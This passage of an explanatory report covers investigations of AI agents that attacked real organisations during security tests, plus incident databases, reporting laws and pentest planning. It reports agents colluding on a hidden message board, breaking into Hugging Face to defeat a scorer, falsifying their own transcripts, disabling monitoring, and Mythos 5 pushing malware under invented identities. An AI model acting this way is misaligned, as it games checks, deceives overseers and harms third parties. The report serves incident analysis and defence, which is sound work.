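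The tool had worked on 27 June, and the failure was in what people decided to do about the alert. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board and didn't see the significance of agents communicating. Responders had identified the board a week earlier, but the information hadn't reached those leaders. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

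After Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. The agents responsible were attacking OpenAI's infrastructure, which was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders investigating the alert found an outside storage account that agents had used, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among its files.

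OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes this exchange as the moment OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face added that it had found the same storage account and the address of an OpenAI server in its investigation.

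The matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of Hugging Face's credentials on the public internet, where another attacker could have found them too. The storage account was weak evidence for the same reason, since the agents got into it with a publicly exposed password or key. The address of OpenAI's internal server is much harder to explain unless the intrusion came through OpenAI. The two companies had gathered their evidence separately before comparing it, which makes the match more convincing than if one had searched for what the other had described.

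OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security company, to validate its key findings and help identify improvements. This is a useful check on the technical findings, but CrowdStrike worked in support of OpenAI's outside lawyers, and so on behalf of the company under investigation.

*Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, calls it fortunate that the agents hacked Hugging Face, because otherwise outsiders would never have learned about the failures inside OpenAI. The alert on 19 July didn't depend on Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably have discovered the attack on its own systems anyway, but it is unclear whether the company would have published the details.

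### How the outside team chose its transcripts

Two METR staff members and one researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and what did OpenAI use them for?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
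5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of the test contribute to their behaviour?

They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and analysed two main bodies of evidence: a copy of the agents' message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files, and the agents' traces, which METR calls transcripts.

METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be exploited through the intended weakness, and METR thinks such tasks pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

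For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. This was a sensible way to investigate how the intrusion happened, but it made the transcripts poor evidence of how agents in general behaved. An agent that read about the attack on the message board and stayed out of it would probably not appear in the set, so nearly every agent in it would seem to be a willing participant.

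The team pointed out this limitation in a draft, and OpenAI invited it back. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had interacted with the main board, whether or not they had attacked anyone. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The team could now take the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack and count how many joined in, which the first set had not allowed. More than 90% joined quickly, although some may have taken part only briefly.

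To estimate how much was still missing, the investigators also drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the messages, but that the transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of the board's activity because many transcripts had gaps.

With a sample of 100 messages, if the team had traced 91 to an action, the true share would be between about 84% and 96% (at 95% confidence). More importantly, the method only works for messages still on the board, so it can't detect an agent that read the board without writing or communicated somewhere else. The team found that agents had also exchanged files through outside services and other parts of the same internal service. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication on that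 service. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The reasoning text let the outside team test Hugging Face's explanation of the motive. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers to their tasks. But they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for not using the intended weakness. They broke into Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to see records of other test runs and learn how the scorer worked. METR concludes that this mattered more to them than finding legitimate solutions.

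The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to defeat a check that OpenAI had never switched on. They could have submitted their answers and passed without the attack.

Hugging Face correctly inferred that the agents wanted to cheat, but it was mistaken about what they needed. It could hardly have learned more from its evidence, because an agent searching for solutions would open many of the same files as one searching for clues about the scorer. Reasoning text isn't a perfect guide to motive either, but messages on the board support the same explanation. Hundreds of agents had been working on ways to fool the scorer before the attack began.

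The reasoning text also shows that the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research, and METR describes a general inclination to help their "peers". OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some settings, and one of its researchers suggested that this might explain the inclination, but the investigation's agreed scope didn't allow the team to find out.

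### Falsified records and missing activity

In the clinic's investigation, the trace was the best evidence of what the assistant had done, but in this case the agents had tampered with some of their own traces. The outside team found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which the agent had falsified one or more entries, so that the recorded tool call or its result didn't match what had happened.

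The entries the team found were small tests and easy to spot. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The 7% is a share of transcripts, not entries, so it doesn't mean that 7% of the evidence was false. However, it is a minimum, because the automated search missed several cases that the team knew about from other evidence, including one by the agent that had founded the message board. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering, or around half under a looser definition.

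The agents' stated aim was always to mislead the scorer, and METR saw no reasoning about misleading human investigators. This makes little difference to the evidence, because a false entry misleads anyone who reads it.

METR can't rule out more serious tampering that left no sign, but considers it unlikely because the team would expect to have also seen some attempts between a crude test and a perfect forgery. This argument is reasonable for the days up to 13 July, when the agents were still experimenting and discussing their progress on the board, but weaker for the following week. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of the computers that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until 20 July. The team had no transcripts from that week, so it couldn't check whether an agent had edited the old messages. If someone had copied the board and hashed the copy on 13 July,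 any later change would have been easy to detect.

Other records were incomplete. The environment sometimes reset itself and wiped an agent's recent activity, and some transcripts ended early. Each transcript gave an approximate start and end time but no times for the actions in between. The team estimated the missing times, then checked its method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI could supply exact times. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment around the start of 12 July, and METR doesn't know why.

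Independent records are the best protection against a false trace. An agent that falsifies an entry in its own transcript doesn't change the logs on Hugging Face's servers, and the message board gave the outside team a second record to compare with the transcripts. Vispute and Kadam's separate logs offer the same protection only if the agent can't gain control of the logging system. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

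### AI agents as investigators

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that a model processes). A person would need about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. Even if each of the 1,300 transcripts had been only that long, reading them all would have taken 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years.

The outside team therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents searched the transcripts, supervised further agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked selected passages by hand, but these were hard to understand out of context, so they had to trust the agents a good deal. Safeguards at first blocked the team's work, as they had blocked Hugging Face's. The team couldn't simply switch to another model as Hugging Face had done, and OpenAI gave them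 a version without the safeguards.

The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and described the change as harmless. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have exaggerated, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

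GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation. METR acknowledges that the model might have lied in its analysis and isn't confident that it would have noticed, though it saw no specific case of lying. Having a model from another developer reread a random sample would have been a useful control, because that model would be less likely to share GPT-5.6 Sol's biases. Hugging Face's analysis was less exposed to this risk, since GLM-5.2 had nothing to do with the attack.

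These errors affect some findings more than others. Counts of messages depend on simple searches that a person can repeat. The number of agents that joined the attack depends partly on automated classification, but hundreds of transcripts would have to be misleading in the same way to change the overall result. Descriptions of how the agents felt about what they were doing, or how well they worked together, deserve more caution. METR warns that its examples may make the agents look more honest, or more impressive, than they were.

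The outside team also couldn't replay the incident, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model. OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was understandable after the model had attacked another company, but it kept the team from running experiments like the clinic's 50 replays. For example, the team couldn't give the same agents only solvable tasks to see whether they still looked for the message board. The finding that impossible tasks contributed to the attack therefore rests on what the agents wrote and did, without an experiment to test it.

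### How independent was the outside team?

OpenAI set many of the investigation's limits. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on its own systems on 19 July. It also requested the question about the nature of the test. The agreement excluded the extent of the damage, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident. The decision on 27 June to let the test continue fell within the chosen period, but the team had no mandate to judge it. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of that decision, which may have been the best chance to prevent the intrusion.

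OpenAI could also redact any information that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the team's private report, and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. It also commented on the draft, and the team made changes to structure, emphasis and tone.

METR says none of this changed its conclusions. It states at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to them. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It describes OpenAI as forthcoming, and the record supports this. OpenAI twice invited the team back, and gave it a much larger set of transcripts after the team criticised the first one.

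In a footnote to its reply, METR writes that it depends on good relationships with AI companies and knew that a damaging report might discourage others from inviting investigators in. These considerations influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its substantive claims. A reader can reasonably trust the counts and still suspect that the criticism is milder than it might have been.

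These limits are the basis of the case for giving outside investigators legal powers. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records and witnesses, and airlines don't decide which questions the board may ask. An investigator with similar powers could have demanded the records from May and questioned the staff who were on call on 27 June. The voluntary arrangement had the advantage of speed, since the team reached its agreement with OpenAI nine days after the company had linked its agents to the intrusion, when much of the evidence was still fresh. A body with legal powers would need to start as quickly, or short-lived evidence would be gone before the body could demand it.

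The arrangement also depended on OpenAI's staff feeling free to talk. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the intrusion, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been METR's main technical contact. He says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

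OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information, denies that it punished them for raising concerns, and says it remains committed to outside evaluators. It isn't clear from the public statements who is right. None of this weakens the findings from August, but whatever the reason, employees may now be more careful about what they tell outsiders, and the next team could find fewer than nine researchers willing to talk at length.

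### The California lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power to demand answers. His office subpoenaed OpenAI in October, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), and sued the company on 16 November, alleging that it created a public nuisance and misled people about the safety of its testing. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes him describing the intrusion as "only one of 80 known incidents".

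According to the complaint, OpenAI told state investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. Not all of the 80 cases were successful attacks, and some may have caused no harm. Part of the difference may come from how each side defines an incident. Even so, the difference suggests that an investigation limited to one intrusion and 18 days could have left out a lot.

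OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI developer has found, and pointed to its published reports as evidence that it has been open. Bonta argues that the extent of the problem is still unknown because the company hasn't been open enough. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers will be able to demand records that METR could only request.

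## What other investigated incidents show

OpenAI admitted on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own test records for similar cases. By mid-September, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had confirmed that AI agents had attacked real targets during security tests. Several of the attacks had happened months earlier.

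| Case | Attack | Tester or developer learned of it | Public | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July | A search of old transcripts |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September | Staff were gathering transcripts for an outside review |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | 18 September | The testing company told Google, and later a newspaper asked |
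| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August | Monitoring of network traffic |

### Anthropic's search of its old tests

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the prompts told the models they had no internet access. The connection was actually open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises.

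Anthropic used AI agents to search 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web domain matched the fictional target's name. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's stolen credentials to go further into its systems.
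- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic could at first reach two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. An investigator who waits for victims to complain would have missed these cases. Hugging Face, by contrast, had detected its own intruder.

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told that everything was simulated, and they repeated this in their reasoning text. The newest model had also stopped on its own, which the company took as grounds for cautious optimism.

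Six weeks later, Anthropic (2026) withdrew much of this in a longer assessment, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on their reasoning text alone. Its researchers had since rerun the models from chosen points in the transcripts with edited evidence, a variant of the replays described earlier. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but attacked anyway, stopping only when the proof was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same tool results one at a time without the preceding context, were much more likely to recognise that a system was real.

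The research model kept attacking in most of the reruns, so its earlier decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7 did somewhat better. It knew its target was real but assumed the exercise covered it, and it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both can be causes, as with the clinic's unrestricted sending tool and the stranger's email, but they need different fixes. Closing the connection protects the next exercise but doesn't change how the model will behave when another barrier fails. In a simulated copy of the PyPI scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action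 about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%.

Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning text after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the biased reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions during a run reliably caught the behaviour.

### How Anthropic missed the fourth incident

The first search had missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed them in August, while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and found in them a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

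Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then read. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. Finding all four is reassuring but not strong evidence, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). The engineers also knew about those four when they ran the search.

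The phrase "similar severity" leaves open whether there were milder cases. In October, Anthropic described other activity by its agents without naming the websites involved. Two people with knowledge of the matter told *The New York Times* that agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, according to an extract reproduced by Willison (2026).

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, lets employees share confidential information, and runs for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR's November report on Anthropic covered the company's use of AI in its own research and was separate from the investigation of the break-ins, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* For now, the Mythos 5 case is the easiest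 for outsiders to check because Anthropic has released the transcript.

### One testing company and four developers

Meta's case became public when Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported it, citing unnamed sources. Meta confirmed the incident on 5 August. Irregular was again the testing partner, and Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed an error by Irregular.

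Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, once by guessing a password and twice with login details it found in public records. Irregular told the affected developers in late July, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), but Google announced nothing until *The Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. Google argued that it had no need to, because the model had stopped each time before doing further damage. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google did notify the authorities. Most security teams would treat the use of a guessed password to enter another company's system as an incident, even if the intruder did no further damage.

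Google also says that Gemini believed the real companies were part of the test. Anthropic said the same about its models in July but changed its mind after running experiments, so Google's claim needs the same kind of check before anyone relies on it.

OpenAI also had an incident involving Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face intrusion, in which a model attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of a fictional target. Anthropic and Google describe the same coincidence of names, and some of these models may have been given the same exercise.

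This makes the four developers' cases much weaker evidence about AI models in general than they seem. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that the problem lies in the supply chain for tests, and that Anthropic's four incidents are not four independent failures. The shared cause explains why the models could reach the internet, but not why they behaved differently once they were there. The developers' transcripts are the only good evidence about that difference.

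Irregular's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, adds little beyond confirming that internet access was "unintentionally made available". CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the company also defended giving models internet access as necessary to test their abilities fully. The Record noted that the account did not give the total number of incidents. That total is the most useful figure still missing, because only Irregular could compare all four developers' cases.

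In an August letter released by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), politicians pressed Meta on how it contains and monitors its models and on who may approve weaker safeguards during a test.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI's case differs from the others because the agents were supposed to have internet access. The institute was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and it allowed internet access so that agents could download tools.

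On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines. They then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and by hand, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. The earliest action was from 25 July.

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented identities to vouch for the code. When someone publicly warned that the code was malware, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but credits this largely to human vigilance and says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided. According to the technical report that Willison quotes, a suspicious member of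 the public had opened the code in an isolated environment, which the agent was briefly able to access.

AISI gives several causes. The agents were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone. General network security monitoring caught them, rather than a system built to watch the test. AISI also admits that it didn't reconsider open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

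This is the most informative of the test incidents because AISI also counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. By its figures, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44. But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One bad run may therefore have led to several others, so the difference between the two models is less certain than it would be if the runs had been independent.

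This description of the incident comes from AISI itself. The institute worked with GitHub, which hosts the project, to remove what the agents had left behind, and said it intended to have METR review the case.

### Cases outside security tests

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Mr Kwon, testified to the Australian parliament in October that the company had since added monitoring that lets staff intervene immediately and stop training if a model uses the internet in ways it shouldn't. His testimony implies that staff could not do this in June. It would take a test or another incident to establish that the new monitoring works.

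Outsiders have found some cases from public traces alone. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers reported that OpenAI agents working on web research tasks had used public wikis as a message board, exchanging thousands of messages over several weeks. Three of the four then reported that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, in May. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, searched its own systems and found edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of queries to one of its databases. The edits apparently started on 12 May, nearly five months before the foundation published its findings.

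These discoveries were possible because wikis keep a public history of every edit. An agent that guesses a company's password leaves traces in private logs, which outside researchers can't search.

### What incident databases record

Many more cases are in public databases, which the clinic's analysts might consult to see what has gone wrong with systems like theirs. The two best known are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which draws on news reports. Meta's case is a convenient test of both because it is a single event with few public facts.

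The OECD's monitor has at least three entries for it:

| OECD entry | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) | The model modified the other company's systems |
| *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) | No damage occurred |
| *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026) | The breach, together with an unrelated court order for Meta to pay $567 million |

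A count of entries would include this event three times, and the first two entries disagree about whether it did any damage. The claim about modified systems matches what one of Mann's unnamed sources said. The monitor labels these summaries as AI-generated, and none of them comes from anyone who examined the affected machines.

The coding is also loose. The second entry classifies the event as an "incident" because an attack took place, though it records no damage. Under the OECD's definition, it would be a "hazard". A researcher who filters the database by category would get a different total from one who applied the definition by hand.

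The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) is more careful, saying only that the break-in "reportedly" happened. But it gives the date as 5 August, when Meta confirmed the case, and the attack must have happened earlier. The OECD likewise files *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) under 1 September, although the entry says the events took place between April and July.

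### Why a count is not a rate

The test incidents were disclosed between late July and September, but the attacks were spread from January to July. The disclosures cluster because of when people started looking, so disclosure dates can make attacks seem to have risen suddenly when they had not. After Anthropic's July announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. More disclosures followed, but most involved the same testing company, so the caution still partly applies.

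The number of entries in a database depends on four quantities. If people use a kind of system N times, a share p of those uses causes an incident, someone notices a share d of the incidents, and a share r of those reaches the database, then the expected number of entries is

N × p × d × r.

A safety analyst wants to know how often an agent run leads to an incident. If the number of recorded incidents doubles in a year, that rate may have doubled, but companies may also have used twice as many agents or searched their logs more carefully, or journalists may have become more interested. The analyst can't tell which from the count alone. Calculating a rate from the 44 agent incidents in METR's 2026 *Frontier Risk Report* would also require the number of times the agents ran.

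The press affects r most. A famous company that hacks another company gets worldwide coverage, while the clinic's leak of one blood test would probably never reach a newspaper. Databases are therefore likely to understate the share of dull failures, such as replies sent to the wrong person, relative to spectacular ones. d can be close to zero without anybody knowing it, and Anthropic's own count of these incidents was zero until July.

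Incident rates can mislead even when the total number of runs is known. Anthropic's first search found 6 affected runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI found 10 in 122, or one in 12. This roughly 1,900-fold difference doesn't measure how much more dangerous AISI's tests were, because the two totals count different kinds of runs. Every AISI run had an open connection by design, whereas Anthropic's total includes every run that could have reached the internet, and in many of those the models may never have had a working connection. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, because both organisations had removed safeguards that released models normally have.

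Incident databases are much more useful for suggesting tests than for estimating frequencies. One confirmed case shows that something can happen, so the clinic's analysts can turn entries into misuse cases and test for them. They need the clinic's own logs to estimate how often each one happens.

### Duties to keep logs and report incidents

Laws that require reporting could raise d and r, at least for serious cases. Several now exist, but most wouldn't clearly have covered the break-ins described above.

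| Rule | Who has the duty | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 (logging) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (serious incidents) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | No practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (serious incidents) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Applies since August 2025 |
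| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Applies from January 2027 |

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Related articles require providers and the organisations that use the systems to keep the logs for at least six months. But Article 12 lists what a log must contain only for remote biometric identification. For other systems, a log of times and tool calls might comply even if it left out the assembled context, which was the record the clinic needed most.

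Under Article 73, the provider must report a serious incident no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Before informing the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. If a similar rule covered rented models, a provider would have to inform the authorities before replacing the version that had leaked a patient's results. Articles 12 and 73 depend on the high-risk rules that the EU has postponed.

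Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice for these models sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, but the legal duty still applies to Meta. It is less clear how far that duty covers a break-in by a model during a test, especially if the provider has not yet released the model.

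California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if the model uses it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A model that guesses a stranger's password and then leaves the system would meet neither condition, so Google's silence over the summer may have been lawful in California. New York's law will shorten the deadline to 72 hours.

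Older laws matter more for the clinic. If it were in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation would require it to report the leaked blood test to the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of the leak, unless the leak was unlikely to put the patient's rights at risk. The clinic noticed the message on Thursday, so its report would be due on Sunday, possibly before the model's provider had answered its first question.

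## How a penetration test of an AI system is carried out

After the leak, the clinic stops its mail software from joining emails from different senders into one conversation, and adds a filter that blocks emails containing instructions aimed at the assistant. The search still covers every patient, and the sending tool still accepts any address. The manager hires a penetration tester to find out whether an outsider could still get a patient's file.

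NIST SP 800-115 (Scarfone et al., 2008) divides a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. The tester maps the system during discovery and tries to exploit its weaknesses during the attack, then often returns to discovery because a successful step has exposed something new. The guide doesn't cover language models, but the clinic can use its planning advice almost unchanged.

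### Written authorisation and scope

A penetration tester uses the same methods as a criminal, and in most countries only the owner's permission makes this legal. Scarfone and colleagues therefore recommend a written plan that states who will do the testing, which systems they may attack, which methods they may use and how they will handle the data they obtain. The plan should also list the systems that are off limits, which for the clinic would be its live mailbox, the real document store, the laboratories' computers and the model provider's servers.

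If part of a system runs on another company's network, that company usually has to consent to the test in writing too. Because the clinic rents its model, the tester's hostile emails will pass through the provider's computers, and the provider might mistake them for a real attack and close the account. The clinic should check the provider's rules on testing and get its written consent before the test starts.

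The tester should also verify that every address on the target list belongs to the clinic. This check deserves more prominence than the footnote Scarfone and colleagues give it, because in several of the 2026 tests that reached real companies, a fictional target's name matched a real web domain. For invented outsiders, the tester can use domains ending in ".test", which internet standards reserve so that nobody can register them.

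### Rules of engagement and containment

The rules of engagement contain the same information as the plan, and also authorise actions that the organisation normally prohibits, such as breaking into an account. They set out when the test must stop and who may restart it. Scarfone and colleagues consider trying to exploit weaknesses the riskiest part of any security assessment, and say that even experienced testers can't eliminate the risk. An AI agent adds to this risk because it chooses its own actions, so the tester can't predict everything it will do.

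The clinic can limit the damage with several controls, and it should check each one before the first hostile email:

| Control | At the clinic | Check before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated copy | Separate computers with the same software, instructions, permissions and mail filter | Compare the settings with those of the live system |
| Dummy data | 200 invented patients, some of whom share a name or an address | Confirm that no record came from the real store |
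| Limited credentials | New accounts that expire when the test ends | Try them on the live system, where they should fail |
| Blocked connections | The copy can reach only the model's provider, and a recorder captures all outgoing mail | Try to reach an outside website from the copy |
| Live supervision | One person watches the tool calls and network traffic, and can disconnect the copy | Disconnect it once as a drill |
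| Stop rule | A written list of events that end the test at once | Make sure everyone knows who decides |

The check on outside connections is easy to skip, and Anthropic's misconfigured exercises went wrong at this step. An instruction to the model doesn't block outside connections. The copy needs access to the provider's model, so the clinic's firewall has to allow that one destination and refuse all others.

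The clinic's stop rule could apply when a message leaves the copy, a real patient's data appears, the copy contacts an unlisted address, or the log stops recording. Scarfone and colleagues add the discovery of a real intruder, and recommend that testers leave the affected systems alone until the organisation has dealt with the incident and approved further testing. Testers can also agree to stop before an action would cause damage. For example, once the recorder has captured one invented patient's file, the tester doesn't need to take the other 199.

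Isolation makes the test less realistic because the copy may differ from the live system in ways that affect the result. An invented patient list with no duplicate names, for example, would hide one of the clinic's known problems. Staff can also distort the result. Scarfone and colleagues observe that administrators sometimes tighten settings before an announced test and restore them afterwards. The clinic should therefore copy its settings before telling staff about the test.

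### Mapping the system in four layers

The tester first checks the clinic's data-flow diagram against the copy. To decide what to examine, the tester can use version 1 of the *AI Testing Guide* (OWASP, 2025), which divides an AI system into application, model, infrastructure and data layers. The guide lists 32 tests, and the clinic could turn some of them into the questions in this table.

| Layer | Tests | Examples | Question for the clinic |
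|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 14 | Indirect prompt injection, sensitive data leaks, limits on agents' behaviour | Can an email or a stored document make the assistant send out a patient's file? |
| Model | 7 | Poisoned training sets, membership inference (working out whether a record was in the training data) | Did anyone tamper with the rented model? |
| Infrastructure | 6 | Supply chain tampering, resource exhaustion, violations of plugin boundaries | Can someone stop all replies by flooding the mailbox? |
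| Data | 5 | Exposure of training data, removal of data while the system runs | Does patient data leave by any route other than the sending tool? |

The guide covers more than a penetration test needs. OWASP argues that testers should examine not only security but also whether an AI system is trustworthy, so the list includes tests for biased content, toxic output and people relying too much on the system. These would suit a red-teaming exercise, but the clinic's tester can leave them out. The clinic's tester also can't test much of the model layer, because only the provider has the weights and training data. OWASP's separate guidance on AI security testing recommends reporting such gaps as findings, because readers might otherwise assume that the tester checked everything.

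The ordinary software around a model is easier to test than the model itself. *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, by a penetration testing manager at the security company NVISO, points out that input checks, logins and rate limits still give the same answer each time. The tester can therefore examine the sending tool without involving the model. OWASP recommends sending tool calls straight to the software that is supposed to check them. At the clinic, the tester asks the tool to send a message to an address that isn't on file, and the tool accepts it. One attempt is enough to prove that the clinic doesn't restrict messages to addresses on file.

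If the tool had refused the call, the tester would have learned almost nothing more by repeating it 150 times. The tester would have needed to try different kinds of call, such as a message with two recipients, only one of whom is on file.

### Choosing a goal and defining success

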